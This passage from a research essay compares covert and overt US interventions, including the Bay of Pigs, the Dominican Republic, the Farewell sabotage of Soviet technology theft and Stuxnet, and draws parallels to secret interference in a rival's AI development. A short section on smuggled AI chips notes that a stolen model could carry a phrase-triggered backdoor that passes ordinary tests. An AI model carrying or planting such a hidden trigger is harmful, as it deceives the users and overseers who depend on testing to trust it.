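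By then few people could have believed the denial. The *New York Times* had reported in January that the United States was helping to train an anti-Castro force in Guatemala, and Cuba accused Washington at the United Nations as soon as the bombing began. Within about a week of the landing, Kennedy had publicly accepted responsibility. He had chosen a worse landing site and a weaker air attack to make the operation deniable, but gained almost no deniability. Bissell, quoted in *Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke 2018), later said that it "made no sense to pay a price in terms of impaired operational capability" when the world was sure to blame the United States anyway.

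Deniability reduced the invasion's chances, but they were already poor, and the Trinidad plan might also have failed. Bundy concluded in September 1961 that the invasion would have failed even if the second air strike had gone ahead and succeeded. The exiles faced an army and a militia many times larger than their own force, and the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, had given them only "a marginal probability of success".

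Kennedy also had no good way to rescue the operation. Ray Cline, a senior CIA official, later explained that once a secret military operation comes to light, the government behind it must either abandon its allies or go to war openly. Kennedy chose to abandon his Cuban allies. In May his aide Arthur Schlesinger studied how Britain kept its secret service under "continuous policy control", according to papers posted by the National Security Archive (2026).

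### The open landing in Santo Domingo

Juan Bosch, a left-leaning reformer, won the Dominican Republic's first open democratic election in decades in December 1962. The army overthrew him after seven months in office. On 24 April 1965 junior officers removed the unpopular government that followed and called for Bosch's return. They called themselves Constitutionalists, and the commanders who resisted them became known as Loyalists.

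Over the next few days the Constitutionalists seemed to be winning. American diplomats, who had almost no contacts in the movement, cabled Washington that communists were taking over. On 28 April Johnson sent 500 Marines to protect the evacuation of foreigners, including the 1,172 Americans officials believed were in the country. Two days later he ordered in the 82nd Airborne Division, and by mid-May some 23,000 American troops were ashore. O'Rourke calls the operation the first open American intervention for military purposes in the Western Hemisphere in more than thirty years.

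The United States landed troops openly but at first concealed their purpose. The Joint Chiefs told the commander, General Bruce Palmer, that his announced mission was "to save U.S. lives" and that his unannounced mission was "to prevent the Dominican Republic from going Communist". American officials also demanded that the Loyalist leader send them an invitation mentioning the danger to Americans. On 2 May Johnson disclosed the second reason, telling the public that the United States would not accept another communist dictatorship in the hemisphere.

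The Organization of American States (OAS), whose charter forbids intervention, provided legal cover after the troops had landed. On 6 May its members voted 14 to 5, with one abstention, to create an Inter-American Peace Force. The 14 votes met the required two-thirds majority and included one from the delegate of the Dominican government that had just fallen. Brazil and several smaller countries sent troops, and a Brazilian general took command, but most of the soldiers were still American.

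Because the intervention was open, people could check what the government said about it. Rusk told a closed session of Congress that officials had identified eight communist leaders among the rebels and 40 to 50 Cuban-trained Dominicans. McNamara told Johnson that the CIA probably could not show that Castro was directing anyone. After the landing, officials in Washington asked the embassy for more evidence of a communist takeover, but the embassy could not supply it. Johnson seems to have sincerely feared a "second Cuba", but he acted on very poor information.

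Acting openly also let Johnson add troops. His force grew from 500 to about 23,000 in three weeks, and he did not have to hide where the soldiers came from. Kennedy could not send even a few fighter planes without exposing the operation. A government with strong armed forces gives up most of that strength when it acts covertly, and this matters more here than the difference in legality or honesty.

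Johnson then went back to secrecy. The fighting ended in a settlement, and a provisional government prepared elections for June 1966. The 303 Committee, as the 40 Committee was then called, decided to fund Joaquín Balaguer, a conservative former president, secretly, so that American sponsorship "cannot be proven in any way". Officials limited the money to avoid attracting notice. They also worked to keep Bosch in the race, because they thought a Balaguer victory would look illegitimate if Bosch did not run.

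Balaguer won by 57 percent to 39. Bosch complained of secret American support, but international observers called the election free and fair. A CIA poll in May had already put Balaguer 11 points ahead, so the money may not have decided the result. In 1968 the CIA paid a small party to stay in the municipal elections after the main opposition had withdrawn, so that voters would seem to have a choice. Balaguer governed until 1978 and grew increasingly authoritarian.

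### Why leaders choose secrecy

Scholars give four main explanations for why governments hide their interventions. The 1966 election money is a useful third case because the president and country were the same as in 1965 but the method was different.

In *The United Nations and the Accidental Rise of Covert Intervention*, Poznansky (2020) argues that leaders intervene covertly when they have no legal excuse for intervening openly. The rule against intervention rarely stopped American presidents, but they feared that breaking it in public would make the United States look hypocritical and unable to keep its treaties. He counts 18 covert attempts at regime change in Latin America during the Cold War and only three overt ones.

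The documents on Cuba support him well. In February 1960 the head of the navy, Admiral Arleigh Burke, wrote that the United States could seize Cuba by force but would show that it was "not willing to abide by its treaties". Thomas Mann, Rusk's assistant secretary, cited specific articles of the UN Charter, and Schlesinger gave Kennedy a similar argument. In 1965, by contrast, Johnson could say that he was rescuing Americans, and later that he was supporting the OAS. The review *Our covert regime change wars*, in Responsible Statecraft, notes that the United States used the same two justifications in Grenada in 1983.

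But Johnson's officials partly created their own legal justification by asking for the invitation they wanted, and the OAS voted only after the landing. If a government can produce a legal justification in a few days, the lack of one does not fully explain why it chose secrecy. Iraq in 2003 is also hard to reconcile with Poznansky's argument, as he acknowledges, because the United States invaded openly without Security Council authorisation.

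O'Rourke's broader explanation is that leaders weigh an operation's cost, chance of success and strategic value, and usually conclude that secrecy lowers the chance of success moderately but the cost dramatically. The Bay of Pigs cost about $370 million by one estimate, while in 1962 American planners expected up to 18,500 casualties in the first ten days of an open invasion of Cuba. O'Rourke argues that leaders act openly when they expect a quick victory, have public support or have no time to organise a secret operation. All three conditions applied in 1965, when 76 percent of Americans supported the landing.

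Her account fits all three cases, but it has so many parts that almost any decision could fit it. It also assumes that leaders calculate sensibly. In a review in *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), Ryan Grauer asks why rational governments kept using a method that kept failing. All 18 operations that the United States began against communist governments between 1949 and 1961 failed, and nearly all relied on arming dissidents. Joshua Rovner suggests in the same roundtable that leaders may gamble on long shots because they expect to escape blame. The Church Committee had reached a similar view in the 1970s, finding that officials were more likely to act recklessly if they believed nobody would ever learn of their decision.

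Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars* (2018), summarised in Preble's *Covert Wars, To What End?* (2019), gives a different reason. Carson argues that rival governments often know about each other's secret interventions but keep quiet because hawks at home might demand a wider war if the public found out. During the Korean War, Stalin sent Soviet pilots to fight but ordered them to speak only memorised Chinese words over the radio. They forgot the words in their first real battle, and American officials had their own reasons to avoid a public confrontation with Moscow.

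Cuba fits only half of Carson's argument. Fear of the Soviet Union made open invasion less attractive, and the journalist Kinzer writes that the danger of nuclear war led Eisenhower to prefer covert action in general. But nobody in Havana or Moscow helped Kennedy keep his secret. In 1965 American leaders did not expect the Soviet Union to defend the Dominican rebels, so the open landing is consistent with Carson's argument. The argument cannot explain why Johnson hid the money for Balaguer a year later, when the risk of a wider war was just as low. Preble also doubts that the public is as hawkish as Carson supposes. Support for attacking Iran did not surge when American officials revealed in 2007 that Iran was helping insurgents in Iraq.

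Alexander Downes and Mary Lauren Lilley, in a 2010 article on the campaign against Salvador Allende in Chile, emphasise that covert action lets elected leaders do things that voters or legislators might punish them for doing openly. This explanation fits 1966 very well. Senators from Johnson's party, including Robert Kennedy and William Fulbright, had attacked him over the 1965 landing, and O'Rourke thinks Johnson could not risk openly opposing Bosch again. The explanation fits Cuba less well, because many Americans wanted Castro gone and President Kennedy's approval rating rose after the defeat.

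The evidence for Poznansky's argument is strongest on Cuba, because officials wrote down their legal worries at the time. Domestic politics mattered more in 1966, as did the fear that open support would discredit Balaguer and drive Bosch's party out of the race. Most of these motives are compatible with O'Rourke's view that secrecy reduces the downsides of intervening. Her critics are right that this view doesn't explain which downside mattered in a given case, or why leaders so often misjudged their chances of success.

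### What the success rates can show

O'Rourke also compiled a dataset of American attempts at regime change from 1947 to 1989, which contains 64 covert attempts and six overt ones. Her book gives the often-quoted success rates of 39 percent for covert operations (25 of 64) and 66 percent for overt ones (four of six). She warns readers not to make too much of the overt rate because the sample is so small.

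She counts an operation as a success if the forces the United States backed came to power during it, whether or not the United States caused their victory. Of 16 attempts to influence elections, 12 count as successes, but in France, Italy and Japan the parties that received American help were already ahead. She counts Chile from 1962 to 1973 as a single success, although Allende won the election in 1970.

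The covert and overt operations also had different kinds of targets. O'Rourke sorts the operations by purpose. Offensive operations were meant to bring down a rival or break up its alliance, preventive ones to stop a country from becoming a threat, and hegemonic ones to maintain American dominance in the Western Hemisphere. The table gives the totals from her list, excluding two covert operations that the United States called off before they began.

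| Purpose | Covert attempts | Covert successes | Overt attempts | Overt successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 23 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Preventive | 24 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Hegemonic | 17 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 64 | 25 | 6 | 4 |

Covert action and open force both had their worst results against the Soviet Union's allies. More than a third of the covert attempts were offensive, which lowers the overall covert success rate. In the Western Hemisphere, where the targets were weaker, 10 of 17 covert attempts succeeded. All three overt attempts there succeeded, but three cases are too few to prove much.

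Presidents usually sent troops only when they expected to win quickly, which makes overt action look better than it would if they had used it everywhere. On the other hand, O'Rourke says that four of the six overt operations followed failed covert ones, so some of those targets may have been unusually difficult. Chance could also explain the gap in success rates. Of the 70 covert and overt attempts, 29 succeeded, and a random six of the 70 would include at least four successes about 19 percent of the time. The dataset does not establish that open force works better, although the Bay of Pigs is a good reason to think that it often does.

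The success of covert action depended heavily on the method. Nine of 13 coups succeeded, compared with four of 35 attempts to support dissidents, and the few assassination plots all failed. O'Rourke explains this partly by the secrecy-effect trade-off, since a coup needs only a few well-placed officers while rebels need a lot of money and weapons. *The Coordination Tradeoff* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, offers another explanation, based on the number of government agencies involved. Across 66 operations, those with a moderate number did best, because small groups lacked expertise and large ones had trouble coordinating.

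According to O'Rourke, most of the operations did not stay secret, and those that both failed and were exposed did the most damage to relations. In any ten-year period, the United States had about a 5 percent chance of a military dispute with a country it had not targeted. The chance was about 6 percent after a successful covert operation and 50 percent after a failed one. Washington was already on bad terms with many of the countries it targeted, so the operations did not cause the whole difference. But when O'Rourke compared these countries with similar ones that the United States had left alone, failed operations still predicted more conflict. Even successful operations did not make the target countries more cooperative.

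### Secret and open help in elections

Paying a political party is much easier to hide than landing an army. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, to help one side in a foreign election between 1946 and 2000. Of these, 81 were American and 36 were Soviet or Russian. They affected about one in nine competitive national elections in that period. Roughly two-thirds of the attempts were secret.

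In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016), Levin estimated that this help raised the favoured side's share of the vote by about three percentage points on average. That is enough to change the result of a close election, such as Chile's in 1970, but not a lopsided one. He also found that open help worked better than secret help. Every voter can consider a foreign government's open promise of aid or threat to cut it off, whereas secret funding has to stay small.

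This agrees with what happened in Cuba, but the comparison has similar weaknesses. Governments presumably help openly where they expect voters to welcome it and secretly where they fear a backlash. The officials who funded Balaguer thought open support would harm him, and they may have been right about that election even if open help works better on average. Levin could also count only the secret payments discovered later.

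### Iran and the successes nobody hears about

In August 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, who had nationalised the country's British-owned oil industry. The operation nearly failed. Kermit Roosevelt, the CIA officer in charge, asked to continue, citing the "slight remaining chance of success". The coup left the Shah, Iran's monarch, firmly in power and gave the United States an ally for 25 years.

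The revolution of 1979 brought in a government far more hostile than Mossadegh's had been. O'Rourke sees this as part of a common pattern, in which a leader who owes his position to a foreign power can follow its wishes and anger his own people, or defy it and restart the original quarrel. Rivals violently removed roughly half the leaders whom American covert operations had helped to install. But the revolution came 26 years after the coup, and the Shah made many mistakes of his own, so the coup was only one of the causes.

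Many Iranians blamed the United States for the coup from early on, but American officials took much longer to admit their country's role. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright acknowledged in 2000 that the United States had played a significant role, and the CIA released documents that plainly confirmed its own part only in 2013, sixty years after the coup. A government can therefore deny its role or stay silent about it for decades after the people affected have decided who was responsible.

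Defenders of covert action reply that its failures become public more often than its successes. In November 1961, seven months after the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy told CIA staff that their successes went unheralded while their failures were trumpeted. Prisoners taken in a failed invasion talk, while a politician who wins with secret foreign money has good reason to keep quiet about it.

This objection has some merit, but O'Rourke worked from declassified files, and many of the failures she found, such as the attempts to start uprisings in Eastern Europe, were little known. Even with no undiscovered failures, it would take 14 undiscovered successes to raise the covert success rate from 39 percent to half. After so many congressional inquiries and released archives, 14 unknown coups seem very unlikely. Fourteen unknown payments to parties that went on to win are more plausible, but in those cases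 it is hardest to tell whether the money made any difference.

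## The Farewell case: faulty technology fed to the Soviet Union in the 1980s

In the early 1980s the CIA let Soviet spies obtain technology that Americans had deliberately made faulty. The operation targeted Soviet industry, whereas the American operations in Chile, Cuba and Iran had targeted governments. It is the closest Cold War parallel to secret interference in a rival's AI development.

Much of the story comes from two colleagues on President Reagan's National Security Council staff. Gus Weiss, who had proposed the operation, described it in *Duping the Soviets* (1996), an article for the CIA's journal. Thomas Reed added the story of a huge pipeline explosion in *Tech sabotage during the Cold War*, an excerpt from his 2004 memoir. Both men admired the operation, and according to Reed nobody wrote memoranda about it, so there is little to check their accounts against.

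### Export controls and theft

In 1949 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan created CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members agreed on lists of goods that they would not sell to communist countries. Any member could veto another's request for an exception, according to *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), a history in the journal of an association of former American intelligence officers. CoCom lasted until March 1994.

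The members deliberated in private, but the restrictions could hardly stay secret because exporters had to know what they could not sell. Soviet officials studied them closely. Weiss recalled that leading figures from the Soviet computer industry once obtained visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before arriving, they asked to add nearly every American semiconductor and computer firm to the trip. The late request was legal and left the Defense Department no time to object.

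In 1974, following a study directed by Weiss, President Nixon tightened the policy on computer sales to the Soviet Union. American firms could sell somewhat more powerful machines than before, but not the largest ones, and the rules restricted sales of the technology for making them. Soviet engineers would now have to design advanced computers themselves, with whatever help spies could provide. The columnist William Safire (Taipei Times, 2004) presented the KGB's thefts as its response to these limits. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes a similar sequence, in which a Soviet state committee turned to the intelligence services when it could not get technology openly or legally.

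Silicon is the clearest example. Until 1980 the Soviet Union legally bought hundreds of tons of the high-purity silicon used in chips. Western governments then restricted the sales, but Soviet buyers kept getting silicon through smugglers, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), an unclassified white paper.

Export controls cannot explain all the theft, though. Soviet spies had stolen atomic secrets in the 1940s, and the KGB set up a directorate for stealing technology in 1970, four years before Nixon's computer limits. Theft also saved money and years of research. The controls probably increased the theft and changed what the spies looked for.

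They also made the buyers easier to deceive. A smuggler's customer depends on middlemen and can't demand repairs or a refund from the manufacturer, as an open buyer can. The Office of the Secretary of Defense counted more than 300 firms in over 30 countries in this trade. One West German dealer, Richard Mueller, at one time had more than 75 firms. Anyone who got inside such a chain of middlemen could swap the goods. Weiss reports that in the 1970s US Commerce Department officials found an embargoed computer on its way to the Soviet Union and replaced it with sandbags and a note.

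### The shopping list reaches Washington

The KGB's new unit was Directorate T, and its officers abroad were known as Line X. They worked from a formal list of requests by designers in 12 defence industries for particular machines or documents. The Military Industrial Commission approved the requests, funded them and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence, East European services or trade officials. The Office of the Secretary of Defense put the budget at about half a billion rubles a year, roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. In the early 1980s, the Soviets acquired an American memory chip tester that was on the list and copied its design, which saved them several hundred man-years of work.

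Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer in Directorate T, evaluated what Line X collected. He had served in Paris in the late 1960s, and in 1980 he contacted a French friend there and offered to spy. France's domestic counterespionage service, the DST, recruited him under the codename Farewell. He handed over the first documents in Moscow in March 1981, according to AASSDN's *Farewell* (2021), a book summary from an association of French intelligence veterans. Oleson describes him exchanging shopping baskets with a French attaché's wife in a market.

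Vetrov supplied about 4,000 documents according to Weiss, or 4,000 pages according to Oleson. The documents identified more than 200 Line X officers, provided over 100 leads to people those officers had recruited, and listed what the Soviet Union still wanted. According to Weiss, they showed that Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requests. The Office of the Secretary of Defense later estimated that about a third were met each year. Both figures can be right if unmet requests stayed on the list. President François Mitterrand told Reagan about the source at a summit in Ottawa in July 1981, and the CIA had the papers by August.

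### How the plan was supposed to work

Weiss took his idea to William Casey, the director of the CIA, in the winter of 1981–82, and Reagan approved it in January. The CIA would compare the Soviet list with what it could supply, then let Line X find altered versions of the goods through its usual channels. The altered goods had to look genuine on arrival and fail later. Reed describes computer chips built to pass the Soviet acceptance tests and then break down occasionally in service.

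By Weiss's account, altered chips went into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went onto a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon also passed on misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence, which would waste the time of anyone who tried to build from it. Weiss claims that the Soviet space shuttle was a design NASA had rejected. American companies helped prepare the goods for the operation. The FBI ran a separate scheme with an Austrian-born businessman that sold the Soviet bloc millions of dollars' worth of sabotaged equipment, according to a Politico report quoted in Slashdot's *How America's FBI Sabotaged Tech-Stealing Spies from the USSR*.

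The plan relied on Soviet embarrassment. Oleson writes that when stolen equipment broke down, the factory manager got the blame, while the KGB insisted it had supplied the best Western technology. Anyone who found the tampering could easily guess that Americans were behind it, but as Reed points out, Moscow could not protest without admitting that it had been stealing. The United States therefore had less need than usual to hide its role from the Soviets.

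The CIA lost its source in February 1982, about a month after Reagan's approval, when Vetrov missed a meeting in Moscow. He had stabbed a KGB officer to death and wounded his mistress, and the investigation eventually uncovered his spying. The Soviet authorities executed him in 1983, according to Weiss, though *Vladimir Ippolitovitch Vetrov (1932-1985)*, a French national library record, gives 1985.

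Vetrov's arrest made the results harder to judge, because the CIA still had the shopping list but no longer had the man who evaluated deliveries for Directorate T. Weiss does not explain how American officials learned what had happened inside the chemical plants or the tractor factory. Soviet industry could also fail without sabotage. Weiss described its quality control as poor, and the CIA's secret report *Longer Leadtimes* (June 1984) covered Soviet problems in using Western technology. When sabotage is disguised as ordinary failure, even the saboteur may be unable to tell them apart.

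### The Siberian pipeline explosion

By Reed's account, the Soviet Union wanted software to run the pumps, turbines and valves of a new gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. After American suppliers refused, a KGB agent tried to steal it from a Canadian company. American intelligence, with Canadian help, added hidden instructions before the software reached the Soviet Union. The pipeline ran well at first, but then the software raised the pressure far above what the joints and welds could bear. Reed calls the result "the most monumental nonnuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space". An Air Force intelligence chief estimated it at three kilotons, and Weiss told worried colleagues at the White House not to be alarmed.

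Several things count in Reed's favour. He served on the National Security Council staff from January 1982 to June 1983 and drew on unpublished notes by Weiss. He also said that the CIA had cleared the details for publication, according to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*. But clearance does not mean the agency vouched for the story, and Reed had no direct part in the operation. Weiss's 1996 article mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but not altered software or an explosion. Weiss died in November 2003, before Reed's memoir came out.

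The main witness against the story is Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region of Siberia in 1982. In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, he describes a large gas explosion near the city of Tobolsk that April. Workers had laid a pipe through marshland without weights to hold it down or a bend to let it expand. It rose out of the ground on a warm day, then shrank and snapped in the cold that night, and the fire spread to a second pipe 12 metres away. Nobody was hurt, and workers rebuilt the pipes in a day. The pipes supplied the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, not Western Europe. Pchelintsev knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year.

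Although a former KGB officer has reasons to deny that the CIA fooled his service, Reed's own timetable rules out the April explosion. Reagan approved the plan in January, shipments began "within a few months", and in an interview quoted by Oleson, Reed said that the software ran normally for four or five months. Reed placed the blast in the summer, which leaves very little time for stealing and installing the software. Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, puts the blast around Halloween but reports finding no primary documents about it. The export pipeline was still under construction in 1982.

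Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict, found no press reports from 1982 that confirmed the explosion. Their absence is weak evidence on its own that it didn't happen, since Soviet officials kept the Tobolsk fire quiet for 22 years. A review of Rid's book in *Inside Story* adds that declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage do not mention the attack. It also reports that experts doubted anyone could have hidden such code in the simple software of the time. Oleson nevertheless writes that the explosion cost Moscow billions of dollars in exports. A loss that large should have left traces in the records of the European companies that bought the gas, but Oleson cites none.

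It is safe to say that the United States supplied the Soviet Union with faulty technology, and that a gas pipeline exploded in Siberia in 1982. Nobody has produced evidence connecting the two, so the explosion should not count as a known case of software sabotage, although people often call it the first cyberattack.

### Would the plan have worked even if discovered?

Weiss told Casey that the United States could not lose. He called the plan a rarity in espionage, "an operation that would succeed even if compromised". The altered goods would fail if the Soviets trusted them, and if the Soviets discovered the trick, they would "question and reject everything Line X collected", including the genuine items.

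Weiss and Reed disagree about whether the Soviets discovered the operation. Weiss wrote that it "was never detected". Reed said that the Soviets found out in 1985 and could no longer tell which of their systems were sound. Oleson repeats claims from a video documentary that Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who both spied for the Soviets, passed on hints about it. The Soviets could have reacted as Weiss predicted only if they knew about the operation. If Reed is right that they did, there should be evidence of that reaction after 1985, but neither man cites a Soviet document showing that engineers threw out stolen technology.

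Earlier figures show no decline in Soviet demand for Western material. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the number of Soviet requests was growing by about 15 percent a year, and in the early 1980s the Soviets met about 50 percent more of them each year than in the late 1970s. The number of military research projects using Western material rose from over 4,000 a year to over 5,000. These figures are limited evidence because they stop in 1985, many of them cover years before the altered goods could have had much effect, and the officials who published them wanted tighter export controls. Still, they contradict any claim that distrust had crippled Soviet collection by 1985.

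The reasoning also has a flaw, because a suspicious buyer can test the goods instead of rejecting them all. Mikhail Leontyev, another KGB veteran quoted by The Moscow Times, said that the secret purchases were thoroughly checked. A thief will keep stealing as long as the genuine items are worth more than the cost of testing plus the damage from the bad ones that get through. Genuine items could be very valuable. The Soviets estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved them about five years of development. To make theft pointless, the CIA would have had to spoil a large share of what Line X took, or make a few failures disastrous. Weiss was probably right that discovery would still burden the Soviets with testing, delays and quarrels over blame, but that is a much smaller success than the one he promised Casey.

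Washington and its allies also attacked Line X openly, which makes the effect of distrust even harder to isolate. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983, and by Weiss's account Western services expelled or compromised about 200 intelligence officers and their sources. Weiss credits this with the collapse of Line X in Europe. These losses would have cut Soviet collection whether or not anyone in Moscow doubted the stolen goods, and they also closed channels that the CIA could use to deliver more of them. In 1985 the Pentagon published a description of the Soviet shopping list.

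The best-documented distrust arose in Paris, where Mitterrand came to suspect that Vetrov had been an American plant, sent to test whether France would share what it learned. Weiss says that Mitterrand dismissed the head of the DST because of this mistaken belief, though Oleson puts more weight on leaks to the press. Once people know that a secret service plants false material, its allies may also start to doubt what it gives them.

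### Copied and smuggled AI technology

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as CoCom had restricted computers. Any country that turns to smugglers for such chips takes the same risk as the Soviet buyers, because it has to trust brokers whom a foreign intelligence service may control and cannot ask the manufacturer to examine a suspicious part. Occasional faults of the kind Reed describes could do particular harm in a training run, because engineers expect some chips to fail anyway and might not suspect sabotage.

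Stolen software is easier to check than it was in 1982. Engineers can compare a program with a legitimate copy, run it on an isolated machine, and test a stolen AI model on many thousands of questions with known answers. They can also test a suspicious research idea by training a small model first. Soviet engineers had no comparably cheap way to test a space shuttle design.

But large-scale testing, like the Soviet acceptance tests, finds only the faults it happens to trigger. An AI model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what most of them do by inspecting them. A model altered to misbehave only when given a certain phrase could pass every ordinary test. Comparing copies does not reveal a flaw they all share, though an intervener that puts the flaw in every copy also harms its own customers.

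Faulty technology does more harm to a thief that doesn't understand it well. Soviet factories copied one Intel processor so closely that they kept most of its part number. American engineers knew about such copying. *December 1983*, an entry on the German history website Chronik der Mauer, shows an American circuit board with a mocking greeting to Soviet copiers. The East German secret police translated the greeting. The Office of the Secretary of Defense expected copying to get harder as chips became more complex, because the copier would have to work out how hundreds of thousands of connections fitted together. A country with strong AI engineers of its own is more likely to notice that something is wrong with a stolen model. It can also drop the model and carry on with its own work, since it depends far less on stolen technology than the Soviet Union did.

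The victim might not stay silent either. Companies in many countries openly buy the same chips that smugglers sell, so a government that found tampering could warn the world about American products without revealing how it got its own. The warning would hurt American sales even if it were false. If the damage comes from distrust, a believable rumour might work as well as real sabotage and cost much less. Sabotage or rumour could also give the rival a reason to develop its own suppliers, which would be harder for outsiders to reach.

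## Natanz: an enrichment plant sabotaged in secret and later bombed openly

Outsiders could never check how much harm the CIA's faulty chips and turbines did to Soviet industry. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz offers much better evidence, because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, regularly visited and counted its machines. Saboteurs secretly damaged the plant between about 2007 and 2021, and Israel and the United States openly bombed it in June 2025.

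Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to concentrate the uranium-235, and long chains of centrifuges raise the concentration further. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, while bombs usually need about 90 percent. Iran says its programme is peaceful. American and Israeli leaders have long feared that it would give Iran a bomb, or the ability to build one quickly.

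### A worm that looked like bad engineering

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. It infected the equipment that controlled the centrifuges at Natanz and made them run in ways that damaged them, while the operators saw normal readings. The centrifuges were an old and unreliable design, so Iran's engineers had good reason to blame faulty parts or their own mistakes.

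*Stuxnet's Secret Twin* (Langner, 2013) reports that a subtle early version of Stuxnet had infected Iranian control systems by 2007. The attackers released a more aggressive version in June 2009, according to World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War*. Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010, after it had spread to computers outside Iran. The engineers at Natanz must have noticed broken centrifuges before then, but nobody outside Iran knows when they first suspected sabotage.

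Late in 2010 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that enemies had used software to cause problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". He played down the damage, but *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, describes even this admission as out of character for a government so secretive about its nuclear work. In January 2011 the *New York Times* described a large covert operation, and in June 2012 it reported that the United States and Israel had built the worm together, under Presidents Bush and Obama. Neither government has officially acknowledged doing so.

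The operation therefore stayed clandestine for about three years, and five years passed before the public had a detailed account of who was responsible. It probably stayed hidden that long, despite the physical damage, because the attackers kept the damage small enough for the engineers to mistake it for ordinary failure.

### How much time Stuxnet bought

Stuxnet made nearly 1,000 of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges unusable, according to *A Fierce Domain*, and Iran replaced them. Estimates of the resulting delay range from almost nothing to two years. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that American officials put it at 18 months to two years. In a 2013 passage quoted by the Cato Institute, the political scientist Jon Lindsay found at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself".

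Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, was more sceptical. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), she used the IAEA's data to conclude that the 2009 version of Stuxnet was neither very effective nor well timed, and that it may even have helped Iran. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) reports her argument that the worm exposed weaknesses Iran would otherwise have missed. Datamation's *Stuxnet may have strengthened Iran's nuclear capabilities* quotes her as writing that Iran also made progress "while the world thought its nuclear programme had been set back".

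These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The thousand broken centrifuges were about 11 percent of the total. If every centrifuge did equal work and Iran took a full year to replace the broken ones, it lost about six weeks of output. If only half the centrifuges were running and the worm broke only those, the loss was still less than three months. Stuxnet could have caused an 18-month delay only if it also kept Iran from expanding the plant as fast as planned.

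Nobody knows how fast that would have been. Rovner and colleagues point out that Iran's total output of enriched uranium rose while the worm was active. By the Cato Institute's figures, Iran's low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. Stuxnet therefore did not stop the programme, though output might have grown even faster without it.

No one can say how many of the thousand centrifuges would have failed anyway, because inspectors could see that Iran was removing machines but not why. If the earlier version that Langner discovered was already doing damage in 2007, output before 2009 was not normal either, and using it as the baseline would understate the total harm.

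The American estimate also came from the government that reportedly ran the operation. Lindsay and Barzashka had less reason to exaggerate, and their conclusions fit the inspectors' figures better. This evidence supports a delay of a few months better than one of two years.

But American officials reportedly also wanted to persuade Israel that it didn't need to bomb Iran. Israel did not openly attack the enrichment plants until 2025. Stuxnet may be part of the reason, though Israel had other reasons to hold back, including American opposition.

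### Explosions in 2020 and 2021

An agreement limited Iran's programme more than anything else did before 2025. In 2015, after years of sanctions and negotiations, Iran agreed to give up most of its enriched uranium and restrict future production. Rovner and colleagues think sabotage helped at most a little, by making Iranian leaders fear they would not get away with cheating. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the next year.

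In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. In April 2021 another explosion cut the plant's power and damaged centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel, which did not officially admit to either attack. Rovner and colleagues treat the 2021 attack as Israeli and note that the saboteurs used plastic explosives at the same plant where the Stuxnet worm had made cyber sabotage famous. They take this as evidence that explosives still work better than cyberattacks when the aim is destruction. Iran had probably also improved its computer security since 2010, so another worm might have been harder to plant.

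One of Stuxnet's main advantages was that engineers could blame poor workmanship for the centrifuges it wore out. They were unlikely to make that mistake with a bombed power supply. After the bombing, the saboteurs could hide only their identity, and Iran quickly decided who they were.

Within days of the 2021 attack, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet. Most of the work of reaching weapons grade is done by then. President Hassan Rouhani presented the decision as an answer to the sabotage. The attack was meant to slow enrichment, but it gave Iran an occasion to move closer to a bomb. Iran might have taken this step anyway, because it was negotiating with the other parties to the 2015 agreement and wanted leverage.

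Iran's persistence fits the view of Rovner and colleagues that sabotage alone is unlikely to stop a determined state. A country that has started enriching can absorb the losses and keep accumulating material, as Iran did despite the worm, the explosions and the killing of several of its nuclear scientists.

### The open strikes of June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear and military sites, calling the attack pre-emptive. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan in about 25 minutes. Iran's Foreign Ministry noted in a letter to the United Nations that the American president had immediately acknowledged the attack.

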